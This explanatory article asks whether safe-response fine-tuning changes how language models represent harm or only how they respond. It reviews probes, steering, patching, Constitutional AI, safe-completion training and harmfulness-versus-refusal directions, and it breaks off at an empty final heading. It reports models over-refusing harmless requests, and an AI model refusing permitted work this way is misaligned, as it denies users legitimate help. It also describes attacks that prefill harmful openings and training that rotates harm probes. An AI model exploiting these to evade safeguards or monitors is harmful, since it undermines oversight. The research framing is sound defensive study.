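# Does fine-tuning on safe responses change how a language model represents harm, or only how it responds?

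## The question and how it can be tested

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next word in large amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, harmful or harmless. Further training turns it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and behaves safely. This training often includes safe-response fine-tuning, in which developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a safe answer, and train the model to produce that answer. Some of these answers are refusals, and others are harmful replies that a person or another model has rewritten to be helpful and harmless.

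Fine-tuning on safe responses changes what a model writes. It is harder to tell whether it also changes how the model represents harm internally, because models that differ internally can give the same reply. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that a model that recognises harm but fails to refuse needs a different repair from one that never recognises it, and that nobody can tell the two apart from their output. The influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in 2023, holds that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it format and style. If so, fine-tuning on safe responses should leave the model's recognition of harm largely unchanged.

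### One request, followed through the model

Suppose a user types "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" The software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a chat model, it also wraps the sentence in a template of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through the layers of the network (a transformer, the standard design for language models), and each layer uses it to compute an update, which is added to the vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

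Each layer makes two additions. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write them as two updates to the state x that enters the layer:

x → x + a → x + a + m

Here a is the attention update and m is the MLP update. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the state at "house" can include information from "break into". The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes the state at each position separately, including what attention has just added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. For the burglary question, an aligned model should put most of its probability on openings such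 as "I can't" or "Sorry". A base model might continue with a second question or with instructions.

Each position in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model generates the first word of its reply from the state at the last position. Anything the model has computed about breaking into a house must therefore reach that position before it can affect that word.

A language model can be roughly divided into two parts. The first, h, turns the request x into an internal state, and the second, the output mapping c, turns that state into a response, so the response is c(h(x)). Harmfulness recognition is the information in the internal states that separates harmful from harmless content, so it belongs to h. Because the training loss depends only on the output, it does not by itself determine which part has to change.

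A real network has no clean boundary between representation and output, because every layer both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers worse on average. For two of the models, developers had released a checkpoint after every stage of training, which let Laubrock trace the change to weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network upwards, however, the states that carried the change were at the question, which follows the text, rather than at the text itself. Training had changed how the models read out a judgment,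 but through early weights, so equating early layers with representation and late layers with output would misclassify this result.

### Three possible answers

The simplest possibility is that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm unchanged and alters only its response. On this account, the base model already distinguishes requests about burglary from requests about gardening, and fine-tuning links that distinction to a refusal or a safe reply. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states) that works on the base model should then work about as well on the fine-tuned one. Swapping the internal states that the two models form over the words of the request should also hardly affect the reply.

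Alternatively, fine-tuning might change how the model recognizes harm. It could strengthen that recognition, weaken it, or move it, so that the same information lies along a different direction. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar strengthening for truth in OLMo-3, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, where post-training lowered the error of truth probes at every number of training labels. Researchers could detect a gain or loss from the accuracy of a probe newly trained on the fine-tuned model, and a move by applying a probe trained before fine-tuning.

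Training could also leave the model's recognition of harm intact but reorganise other parts of the model, such as the weights that produce harmful text. Harm probes would then give the same result before and after training. Researchers would detect the change only by disabling parts of the network and checking which abilities fail together. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers evidence of this sort. In aligned models, removing selected weights could cut harmful output with far less damage to general ability than in their pretrained counterparts.

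A model may fit more than one of these descriptions. Fine-tuning could slightly change how the model recognizes harm while greatly changing how it maps that recognition to a response, and the results could differ between layers.

### The measuring tools

To build a linear probe, researchers run labelled requests through the model, record the state u at one layer and position, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

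σ(w·u + b)

comes out near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.) They usually grade the probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The number can flatter. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, and measured an AUC of 0.939. With the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, the classifier caught just 30% of the harmful ones.

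A method called difference of means takes less compute because it needs no fitting. The harmfulness direction is the average state over harmful requests minus the average state over harmless requests, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused requests, with the same scaling, gives the refusal direction. With 100 examples per class, Llorente-Saguer's difference of means reached an average AUC of 0.975 across 12 small models.

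Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways. It can also compare a state with a direction, so it can be used to track a prompt through the network's layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) does this for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For harmful prompts, the similarity between the last token's state and the harm direction is close to zero through roughly the first eight layers, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or higher. For harmless prompts, it stays near zero throughout.

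A cosine similarity has to be compared with the values that chance would produce. Model states often occupy far fewer dimensions than the space offers, so chance cosines can be well above the near-zero values expected for random directions in thousands of dimensions. At the positions where *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) locates the decision to refuse, the states of four models used only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. For one of them, an OLMo-3 model, the top 5% of chance cosines began at 0.41, so a similarity of 0.3 would not stand out from chance.

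Probes, directions and cosines only observe. To find out what the model depends on, researchers interfere with a run.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's internal states while it runs. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request could produce a refusal, which implies that something later in the network responds to that direction. The size of the effect also depends on the angle between the direction and the model's own decision boundary, so a real harm signal can have a weak steering effect if it runs nearly parallel to the boundary.

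Patching copies states from one run into another. To study fine-tuning, researchers can start with an aligned model that refuses the burglary question. They replace its states at the words of the request with the base model's states at the same words, then let it continue. If it still refuses, the difference between the two models probably lies elsewhere, in later positions or in the weights of higher layers. Stitching is a cruder, related method that joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other.

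Another tool applies the unembedding before the network has finished. Weng and colleagues take a state from any layer, convert it into token scores, and compare a set of refusal words with a set of compliance words:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

The normalising term of the softmax cancels in the subtraction, so this is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Zero means that refusal and compliance words are equally likely in total, and 2 means that refusal words are about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). Refusal writing is the change in this quantity when a single attention or MLP update is added to the residual stream. An update that raises it equally for all prompts only makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.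 The measure covers only the words on the two lists, so it could almost entirely miss a safe answer that never uses refusal words.

Finally, researchers can prune a model by setting selected weights to zero, then test what it can no longer do. If pruning sharply reduces harmful output but barely affects ordinary ability, that suggests the two rely on partly different weights.

### A rotation of 40 degrees

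"Unchanged" sounds like a plain fact about a model. A toy example with two dimensions shows that it depends on the test.

Suppose the base model places harmful requests around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), with every request within 0.5 of its group's centre. The harmfulness direction is (1, 0), and the best probe checks the sign of the first coordinate. Every request is at least 0.5 from the boundary, so the probe makes no errors.

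Now suppose fine-tuning rotates all the states by 40 degrees. The centres move to (0.77, 0.64) and (−0.77, −0.64), since cos 40° ≈ 0.77 and sin 40° ≈ 0.64. A new probe trained on the rotated states learns the new direction and separates the groups with the same margin as before, 0.5. The old probe still uses only the first coordinate, where the centres are now at ±0.77, so its margin shrinks to 0.27. It still makes no errors, but if the scatter around each centre were 0.8, it would misclassify a few requests while the new probe would remain perfect.

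The rotation preserves the information needed for recognition but changes the direction along which a fixed later computation would have to read it. If the next layer's weights rotated along with the states, every output would stay identical and the rotation would amount to a change of coordinates, but unchanged weights would receive a weaker signal.

In real models, the harmfulness direction rotates between the base and instruction-tuned versions, by amounts that vary widely from model to model. Llorente-Saguer compared the directions in four small models and also applied each base model's direction to its tuned version.

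| Model family | Rotation after tuning | AUC, fresh direction | AUC, old direction | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms, fresh → old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64% → 60% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 83% → 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75% → 18% |

Llama-3.2 is nearly the toy case, and it appears unchanged if judged by AUC alone. In Gemma-3, the direction fitted before fine-tuning is almost useless at a strict threshold, although a newly fitted one works well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) produced a larger change by training models against harm probes that were repeatedly refitted. The probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, while harm remained linearly readable.

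### What probes cannot show

A probe is itself a trained model, and it may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, then gave the same probes a meaningless task in which every word in the dictionary had a random tag, so only memorising the words could help. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. Weng and colleagues ran a comparable control for harm, with shuffled labels, and their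 probes' accuracy fell to near chance.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a way to judge probes. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the representation. The objection is reasonable, because a tag that depends only on the word is easy to recover from any state that still identifies the word.

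Random labels also don't help detect a probe that has learned a real difference other than harm. Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, which differ in more than harm. Every prompt in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while most of the harmless Alpaca instructions do not. Llorente-Saguer found that the full stop alone separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, and removed it before taking measurements. Topic words are harder to remove. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a freshly fitted harm probe gave its highest scores in a broadly benign text to the token "bomb". One defence is to test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in the XSTest collection. On those prompts, Llorente-Saguer's directions still had average AUCs of at least 0.975.

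Even with a clean probe, the direction found depends on how the model's states are read. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways, taking the largest value of each coordinate across the whole prompt or taking the state at the last token, and the two harm directions were about 73 degrees apart. A comparison that reads the base and aligned models differently could therefore show a rotation that fine-tuning didn't cause.

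A probe can recover information that a model does not use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a counterpart trained on ordinary data and 50% by chance. Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random vectors instead, the corresponding accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, a harm probe that succeeds on an aligned model may be detecting information left from pretraining. Checking this requires the same measurement on the base model.

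Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained a probe on the states of BERT, a model that predicts words in context, and deleted the direction it found. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information this way reduced the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94% to 12%, while removing as many random directions reduced it to 56%. A probe could also find where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not make the predictions less accurate. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model's predictions depended on the property.

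The deletion method removes only linear information and can also remove unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer techniques, and both removed the target information more precisely.

Many studies delete only a single direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a model stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can recover y without loss from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it also used the first copy and stays the same if it used the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y. In Jiang's small sequence models, probes refitted after the deletion recovered their original accuracy in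 every case checked.

Harm seems to be represented less redundantly than that, at least in small models. When Llorente-Saguer deleted the harmfulness direction and fitted a new one, the average AUC fell to about 0.60 with one method of reading the states and 0.78 with another. The refit still needs to be run each time.

Stable probe accuracy also doesn't prove that a model's representations are unchanged. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), an OLMo-3 model went through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Its accuracy in recalling items from its context dropped from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a refitted probe for the same information showed no trend. Those results could mean that only the mapping from representation to output changed, but they are equally consistent with a small loss of information that the probe was too coarse to detect.

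Evidence that models represent more about harm than they use is recent and thin. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* swapped parts of an OLMo-3 model's internal states between matched requests, using 42 pairs. The more moral content the swapped part included, the more closely the model's moral judgments followed it. Its refusals responded to a single dimension, the level of harm, and adding further moral content had no effect on them. In a less thorough version of the test, Llama-3.1's refusals did draw on broader moral content.

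## What training on safe responses asks of the model

### How developers make the safe answers

The practice of rewriting harmful replies and training on the result goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers began with a model trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then prompt it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply strongly advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk. For training, the researchers paired the original request with this new reply and left out the first reply and the critique.

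In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", researchers had a helpful model revise its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times. People had written 42,496 of the prompts while trying to provoke harmful answers, and a model generated the rest. Each revision followed one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The researchers collected all four revisions and, to keep the trained model helpful, added two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests. They then trained a pretrained model on the whole collection for one epoch. Crowdworkers judged the new model more harmless than the helpful model, but less harmless than a model trained on human judgments of harm. They also judged it less helpful than either. A later stage of reinforcement learning made it more harmless.

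Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The revisions were also rarely evasive. The wifi reply, for instance, gives no help with hacking but avoids stock phrases such as "I can't answer that".

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training three years later to address a weakness of refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. They attribute the difference to refusal training, which focuses on the apparent intent of the request,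 although the danger comes from the content of the answer.

In the supervised stage of this method, developers attach the relevant safety policy to a prompt, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. Each training example pairs the original prompt, without the policy, with the reasoning and the answer. Harmless requests get a full answer, and requests for restricted material get general guidance without operational detail. If even general guidance would be unsafe, the target is a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. The model also learns to write out an assessment of the request, whereas Constitutional AI leaves the critique out of its training pairs.

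Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour, with a reward for each answer of

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. A full manual might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and a broad overview of well-known methods with h = 0.7 and s = 1 would earn 0.7. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer.

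Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training by training two otherwise matched models, one with each method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was similar between two released models, GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions, and o3, trained on refusals. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. Those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the matched pair is the better test.

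The unsafe answers that remained were milder. On prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illegal help. On malicious prompts in general, its safe answers scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, but part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that adds safety education scores 2.

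OpenAI ran all of these evaluations on its own method. The two methods differ mainly in the reinforcement learning stage, so the results do not isolate the effect of supervised training on safe answers.

More recently, Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chats that contained no harmful requests. It made the assistant's turns warm and de-escalating, meaning calm and polite without giving in to pressure, and the user's turns blunt and sceptical. They fine-tuned four small models on about 3,000 of these exchanges and tested them on 300 harmful instructions. For comparison, they trained other copies on chats in which only the assistant was made warmer or only the user blunter. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that each model failed to refuse.

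| Fine-tuning data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 96% | 40% | 61% |
| Warm assistant | 52% | 56% | 49% | 36% |
| Blunt user | 18% | 22% | 36% | 32% |
| Blunt user and warm, de-escalating assistant | 42% | 28% | 41% | 27% |

Rewriting both the user's and the assistant's turns gave better results than warmth alone on all four models, but only the difference for Llama remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Two of the four models were no safer than before fine-tuning. The improvement doesn't seem to come from the rewritten assistant turns, because rewriting only the user's turns worked better on three of the four models. Cheung and Yang counted an answer as harmful unless it contained one of about 30 refusal phrases, so safe answers without those phrases were counted as harmful.

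They also measured the angle, inside the models, between a direction for warmth and a direction for compliance with harmful requests. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.85 to 0.03 after either kind of warm fine-tuning. This measure therefore did not track the difference in behaviour between the two fine-tuned versions, one of which failed to refuse 56% of the harmful instructions and the other 28%.

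### The loss scores only text

Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whatever the safe answer looks like. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the target answer, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position, the model receives the request and the correct answer so far, and the loss depends only on the probability it gives the correct next token. A correct token given probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, while one given probability 0.99 adds 0.01. The loss has no term for the residual stream or for whether the model has classified the request as harmful.

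Training changes the weights to lower the loss, and the chain rule gives the direction of each change. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. For every other token, the derivative is that token's probability. The gradient passes back from the scores through the unembedding and every layer below it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its weights have some influence on the final scores and receive some gradient, unless the developers have frozen them. A loss that depends only on text can therefore change the weights that recognise harm as well as those that use that recognition to produce a response.

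A low loss also doesn't indicate which of these changed. For example, the 40-degree rotation described earlier can leave the loss unchanged. What training does inside the model depends on the starting weights, the data and the optimiser's path. Methods such as DeepAlign, which also uses rewritten answers, train the internal representations directly.

### A toy model with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show how much the starting point matters. Let x be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The first weight, a, determines how strongly the internal state a·x separates the two, so it stands for recognition. The second, b, determines how strongly the output responds to that state. The logit for a safe response is

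z = b·a·x

and the probability of a safe response is σ(z), using the same squeezing function as in a linear probe. The training data pair harmful requests with safe responses and harmless requests with ordinary answers. By symmetry, the loss is the same for both kinds of request, L = −log σ(ab). One step of gradient descent with step size 1 then changes the weights by

a → a + σ(−ab)·b

b → b + σ(−ab)·a

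The factor σ(−ab) is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong kind of response. Each weight changes in proportion to the other's value, because changing a has no effect on the output if b is zero, and vice versa.

A model that recognises harm but doesn't use that recognition in its output has a = 1 and b = 0. It is as likely to respond safely as not, since σ(0) = 0.5. The first update adds 0.5 × 0 to a and 0.5 × 1 to b, which leaves a at 1 and raises b to 0.5. For the second update, σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so a grows by 0.38 × 0.5 to about 1.19, and b grows by 0.38 × 1 to about 0.88. Once the output begins to use the recognition, training strengthens the recognition too, even though it was adequate from the start.

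In a second case with the same data and loss, a starts at 0.1 and b at 1. The model barely tells the two kinds of request apart, but its output is ready to respond to the difference. Since σ(−0.1) is about 0.475, the first update adds about 0.475 to a and 0.0475 to b, so recognition changes ten times as much as its use.

With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant throughout training, so we can calculate each model's final values of a and b. Suppose training stops when ab = 3. Both models then give the right kind of response about 95% of the time, and nobody could tell them apart from their outputs. The first model has reached a ≈ 1.88 and b ≈ 1.59, with most of the change in b, while the second has reached a ≈ 1.60 and b ≈ 1.88, with most of the change in a.

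The example illustrates how the loss works but proves nothing about real language models, which have billions of weights, most of them also serving other purposes, and no single number for recognition. If base models already separate harmful from harmless requests well, the first starting point is the closer analogy, but only measurements on base models can establish whether they do.

### The first few tokens

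Early evidence on what safety training changes came from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared base and aligned versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers gave each pair harmful requests followed by harmful answers, and measured how far the two models' next-token predictions differed at every token of the answer. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

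Base models can already continue a refusal before any safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a standard test set, and Gemma's base model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues forced the answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even "I apologize" alone lowered them to about 14%. Refusals are common in ordinary text, and a model that has begun one tends to finish it. Safety training could therefore succeed on its own data by changing little more than the opening words. Consistent with this, Llama-2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers to the test set with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

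Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use gradients to explain why training mostly changes the opening of a refusal. If the base model already gives the next token of the refusal a probability of at least 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). With ε = 0.01, the factor √(2ε) is about 0.14, so later tokens that the model already predicts with high probability contribute little to learning.

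The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of the later tokens, which real models do not. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama base models and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off. They consider values of around 0.5 high for open-ended text, but at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer restricts anything. The theorem therefore does not cover the measured case, though the mechanism may still explain part of the concentration.

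*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also starts from the gradient but gives a different reason. It argues that later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradient whatever the training method. The two explanations predict different results for rewritten answers. If predictable wording is the cause, a varied answer should keep producing useful gradients well past its opening, but if position is the cause, the gradients should be weak in its later parts, as they are in a refusal.

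The concentration also depends on the training examples. People who write refusals rarely begin with half a harmful answer, so the model never learns to stop partway through one and refuse. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then refuse, and trained the aligned Llama-2 on them along with ordinary requests. When they forced the model to begin with ten tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 51.5% of cases before this training and 2.9% after. The training also made its predictions differ from the base model's much further into harmful answers.

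A change that is "a few tokens deep" may involve any layer of the network, because every layer helps compute the first word of a reply. A change in that word could come from stronger recognition of harm in the middle layers or from a new use of that recognition near the top. A model can also hold information about harm well past the opening, even where its next word gives no sign of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at points throughout an answer, up to 500 tokens in, and recorded the model's states there. A linear classifier could separate safe from unsafe content clearly at these markers, but much less clearly at the ordinary tokens of the answer.

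### Why a rewritten answer might demand more

To refuse, a model only has to classify the request as harmful. It can then begin with the same few words whether the subject is burglary or fraud, and those words largely determine the rest of the text. A rewritten answer to "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" might instead explain what to do if the neighbour is locked out or in danger, whom to call, and why entering without permission is a crime. To write this answer, the model needs information about what kind of harm is at stake and which details would be dangerous, and it needs that information throughout, because a dangerous detail could appear in any sentence.

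An example with invented figures shows how this could affect the loss. Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens, and the model gives the first five a probability of 0.1 each and the other 45 a probability of 0.95 each. The first five tokens then account for about 83% of the loss. If a rewritten answer has 200 tokens, with the first five again at 0.1 each and the rest at 0.5, the opening's share drops to about 8%, and most of the pressure to change the model comes from the body of the answer.

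Uniform targets may also lead the model to rely on cues that have little to do with harm. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, argue that if every harmful request has nearly the same short answer, training can succeed by linking that answer to a simple feature, such as the chat template or a word like "exploit". The loss then falls so low that little gradient remains for learning to recognize the user's intent. They support this with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model and a reinforcement learning run. In the run, refusals depended heavily on the template during the first 40 steps. That dependence then weakened, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, which suggests it was now reacting to sensitive words. After about 100 steps, the training signal had nearly vanished.

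Liu and colleagues wrote harmless requests containing the same sensitive words and paired them with detailed, helpful answers. Together with a second measure to reduce the model's reliance on the template, this cut unnecessary refusals by more than 58%. But the contrast between requests may have mattered more than the length or variety of the answers. They also did not replace the refusals to harmful requests with rewritten, helpful answers.

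*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows more directly that the form of the target influences where training has its effect. Its models write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then a reply. The effect of safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. OpenAI's supervised examples are similar in that they include reasoning about the policy before the answer. Constitutional AI's revised answers don't include this reasoning, so a model trained on them has to make any such assessment without writing it down.

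Training on rewritten answers may not require much more of the model. Many of their tokens are hard to predict only because the same advice can be worded in many ways, so a larger loss doesn't necessarily carry more information about harm. Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose after the opening for harmful answers as well as for refusals. Harmful answers, like detailed safe ones, are specific to the request, so a detailed safe answer might also become easier to continue once it has begun.

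The way developers produce the training data also suggests that fine-tuning may mostly change how the model responds. The helpful model in Constitutional AI could write a safe reply when prompted to, and OpenAI's reasoning model could do so when given the policy. Neither needed new training to recognise what was wrong with the request. If the model being trained has the same abilities, it may only have to learn to use them without the instruction. However, Constitutional AI trained a model that had only been pretrained, not the one that wrote the safe replies, and it may have been worse at recognising harm at the start.

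## Evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately

If fine-tuning can change a model's response without changing its recognition of harm, recognition and refusal should be separable inside a trained model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides the most direct evidence that they are. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues studied three small chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. All three had already been through safety training, so most of the experiments show how an aligned model represents harmfulness and refusal, rather than how training produced those representations.

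### Two positions in the prompt

When Zhao and colleagues removed the template markers that follow the user's request, refusals of harmful AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama-2, from 96% to 59% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. Because the markers add no information about the request, they suspected that the model represents harmfulness by the end of the request and forms its refusal only while processing the markers.

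To test this, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. For each position and layer, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. These averages are the centres of two clusters. They then gave any other state h the score

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre)

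A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. For example, if the two cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2.

The two centres differ in both harm and refusal, so the useful test cases are requests that a model gets wrong. For example, Llama-3 refused a harmless finance question, "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" Its state should fall among those of harmless requests if states cluster by harm, or among those of harmful requests if they cluster by refusal. On average, both patterns appeared, each at a different position.

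| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

They also checked the tokens just before the end of the request and the template markers between the request and the end of the template. The last token of the request was the only position where, averaged over the middle layers, harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both clustered by harmfulness in all three models. At the end of the template, requests clustered by refusal in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2.

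The choice of requests may explain part of this pattern. The wrongly refused requests came from XSTest, as did some of the answered requests behind the harmless centre, so similar wording could have brought the wrongly refused requests closer to that centre. The researchers also selected the harmful requests separately for each position, based on what the model did when its input ended there, so the two columns do not compare the same requests. The full stop that ends every AdvBench prompt could also have affected the results, since it would itself be the last token of the request. Weng and colleagues found higher recognition scores for wrongly refused requests than for other harmless requests, which conflicts with the result here.

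### Two directions from similar requests

Zhao and colleagues then took the harmfulness direction from the states at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction from the states at the last token of the template. Both directions are based mainly on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, although in principle the first compares harmful with harmless requests and the second compares refused with accepted ones. The main difference between them is therefore the token position, so the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" are interpretations that need support from the other experiments.

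On Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1. For comparison, the states of new refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests −0.14. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similarly low 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It also reports a similarity of 0.977 when both directions come from the end of the request and each dimension is rescaled. The separation therefore seems to depend much more on where in the prompt researchers look than on which requests they compare.

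Zhao and colleagues found that adding either direction to a model's states can make it refuse harmless requests. They added each direction at every token of the request, one layer at a time. Llama-3 refused 94% of harmless requests with the harmfulness direction added at layer 9 and all of them with the refusal direction added at layer 11, the most effective layer for each. On Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that a signal of harm is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse.

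Other work suggests that refusal needs computation beyond recognizing harm. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even a very large increase in harm recognition produced no refusals when the attention heads that encode the refusal direction were absent. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that harmful intent could be read from a model's intermediate states, but changing which later layers ran could still reverse the decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) tries to make models safer by training the harmfulness and refusal directions to work together.

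### The reply-inversion task

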